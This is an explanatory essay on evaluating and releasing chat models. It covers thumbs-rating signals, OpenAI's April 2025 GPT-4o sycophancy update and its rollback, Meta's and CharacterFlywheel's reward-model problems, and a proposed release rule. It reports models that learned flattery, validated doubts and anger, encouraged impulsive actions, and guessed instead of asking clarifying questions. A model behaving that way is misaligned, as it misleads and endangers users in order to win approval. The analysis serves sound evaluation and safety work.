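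A company can validly use thumbs-down ratings in prediction-powered inference if it flags every answer that received one and counts all others as unflagged. The estimate would be right on average, but this would save only about 1% of the expert reviews, because a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about seven with a thumbs-down. It would be better to give the grader the user's ratings and follow-up messages along with the answer. If they help the grader spot failures, its scores will correlate more closely with the experts' judgments. The expert sample will correct any errors they introduce.

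### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can do more harm than misreading them on a dashboard. In April 2025, OpenAI trained a model on such ratings and released it to everyone. The company has since described in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, it tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April version combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

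The candidate then went through the usual checks. Its results on test sets were generally good, including most of those about behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said that the model felt slightly off. Others worried more about the change in tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI chose to rely on the good numbers over a feeling that the testers couldn't explain precisely.

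The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

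The first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, to change the training and instructions that had encouraged sycophancy, and to let more users test models before release. In the second, on May 2, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. It would also add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try models early, give more weight to the judgment of staff who tried the model, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

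The promises in the second account are more useful. A measure of long-term satisfaction could still favour an affirming assistant, since people in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues kept rating it as more helpful. The second account's rule that a tester's doubts can stop a release would have applied directly to the decision OpenAI got wrong. OpenAI does not promise in either account to stop using thumbs ratings in training. The accounts also differ on how new this practice was. The first describes the ratings as one of the signals OpenAI normally uses to shape behaviour, while the second says the April update introduced the reward based on them.

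By September 2026, the contractors in Project Lily were scoring ChatGPT's replies partly on whether they avoided flattery, a fault the 2025 tests had not checked for. The main promise was that a poor score could stop a release, but the reports on the project don't establish whether it can.

### Other products trained on live responses

Meta's chatbot used a similar signal, with more signals to balance it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million replies to predict whether a user would give a reply a "Love" reaction. The researchers raised the share of replies with a Love reaction to 10%. Every other reply counted as a negative example, whether the user disliked it or never noticed the button. The chatbot's training also used two other reward models, one for helpfulness, based on expert annotators' preferences, and one for safety. OpenAI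 also had a main reward signal to balance its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so having several signals isn't enough if nobody checks what the combination rewards.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model in production and explains why its developers gave up on rewarding the model directly for predicted thumbs. In a small study, predicted thumbs-up agreed closely with the developers' existing preference model and rose over successive versions, but the developers found four problems with the signal.

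- Users often skipped the thumb when the model asked a clarifying question and clicked it when the final answer came. The reward therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and good wishes, so the reward favoured flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. The reward model could score well by recognising the kind of task instead of judging the reply.
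- The reward model gave too much weight to how happy the user had been earlier in the conversation.

The first problem would have hurt the tenant. The best reply to her question may have been "Which country do you live in?", but a model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would learn to guess instead of asking.

The developers kept thumbs ratings but gave them a smaller role. The model writes several candidate replies, and predicted thumbs ratings help rank them for training, alongside scores from other measures. This limits the damage, because the ratings can only affect the choice among replies the model already produces. They can still slowly push the model towards flattery if the other scores don't penalise it.

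### A rule for releases

The company needs to decide in advance whose judgement counts for what when users and experts disagree about a new version. It makes sense for users to decide on tone, format and whether an answer is useful to them, and for experts to decide on correctness and safety. If the tenant prefers three short paragraphs to a list, a lawyer's taste in layout is irrelevant, but a lawyer should still judge whether the answer gives the right notice period, because the law doesn't depend on whether the tenant would prefer one month or three.

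| Users | Experts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the new version | Find it no worse | Release |
| Prefer the new version | Find more failures | Hold it back and fix the failures |
| Prefer the old version | Find fewer failures | Keep the corrections and rework the presentation |
| Prefer the new version | Are uneasy but can't say why | Delay and investigate |

In the third row, if the old version's failures are dangerous, the company should release the correction and improve the tone afterwards.

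"No worse" needs a definition before anyone sees the results. With 1,000 expert reviews of each version and a failure rate of about 20% for both, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points, so finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a three-point rise in failures. The 70% grader at its best weight would reduce the margin to just under three points. Having both versions answer the same questions also reduces it, because a hard question is hard for both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, this alone brings the margin down to 2.5 points. In Gao and colleagues' translation data, using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance of the prediction-powered estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. Using the same questions works better for single questions than for long conversations, in which the user's second message depends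 on the first reply.

The high-consequence stratum should have its own failure limit, since a small fall in ordinary failures could hide a rise in dangerous ones. A single confirmed severe failure that doesn't occur in the old version is also a reason to stop the release, whatever the averages are.

The fourth row is the one that would have mattered in April 2025. A team following this division of labour could have approved that month's update, because flattery looks like a matter of tone and users liked the tone. The testers who worried about style may also have seen flattery as a matter of tone. But whether a warm reply validates a delusion is a safety question, and experts can answer it only by reading what the model tells people with delusions.

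Delaying a release over vague unease requires a task and a date, because testers dislike changes for all sorts of reasons and a company that waited for everyone to feel comfortable would never release anything. The company could take 200 conversations from the A/B test, half from each version, include plenty that users liked and testers didn't, and have experts judge them without knowing which version produced each one. If the experts find more failures in the new version, that explains the conflict between users and testers, and the experts' verdict decides. If the testers turn out to dislike the new greeting, the users' preference decides. If nobody can explain the conflict by the date, the company keeps the old version in use while it separates the combined changes and tests them in smaller groups.

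Delaying a release usually does little harm, because users still have an assistant that works. Waiting would have held back OpenAI's update by a week or two, and the company withdrew that update within days.
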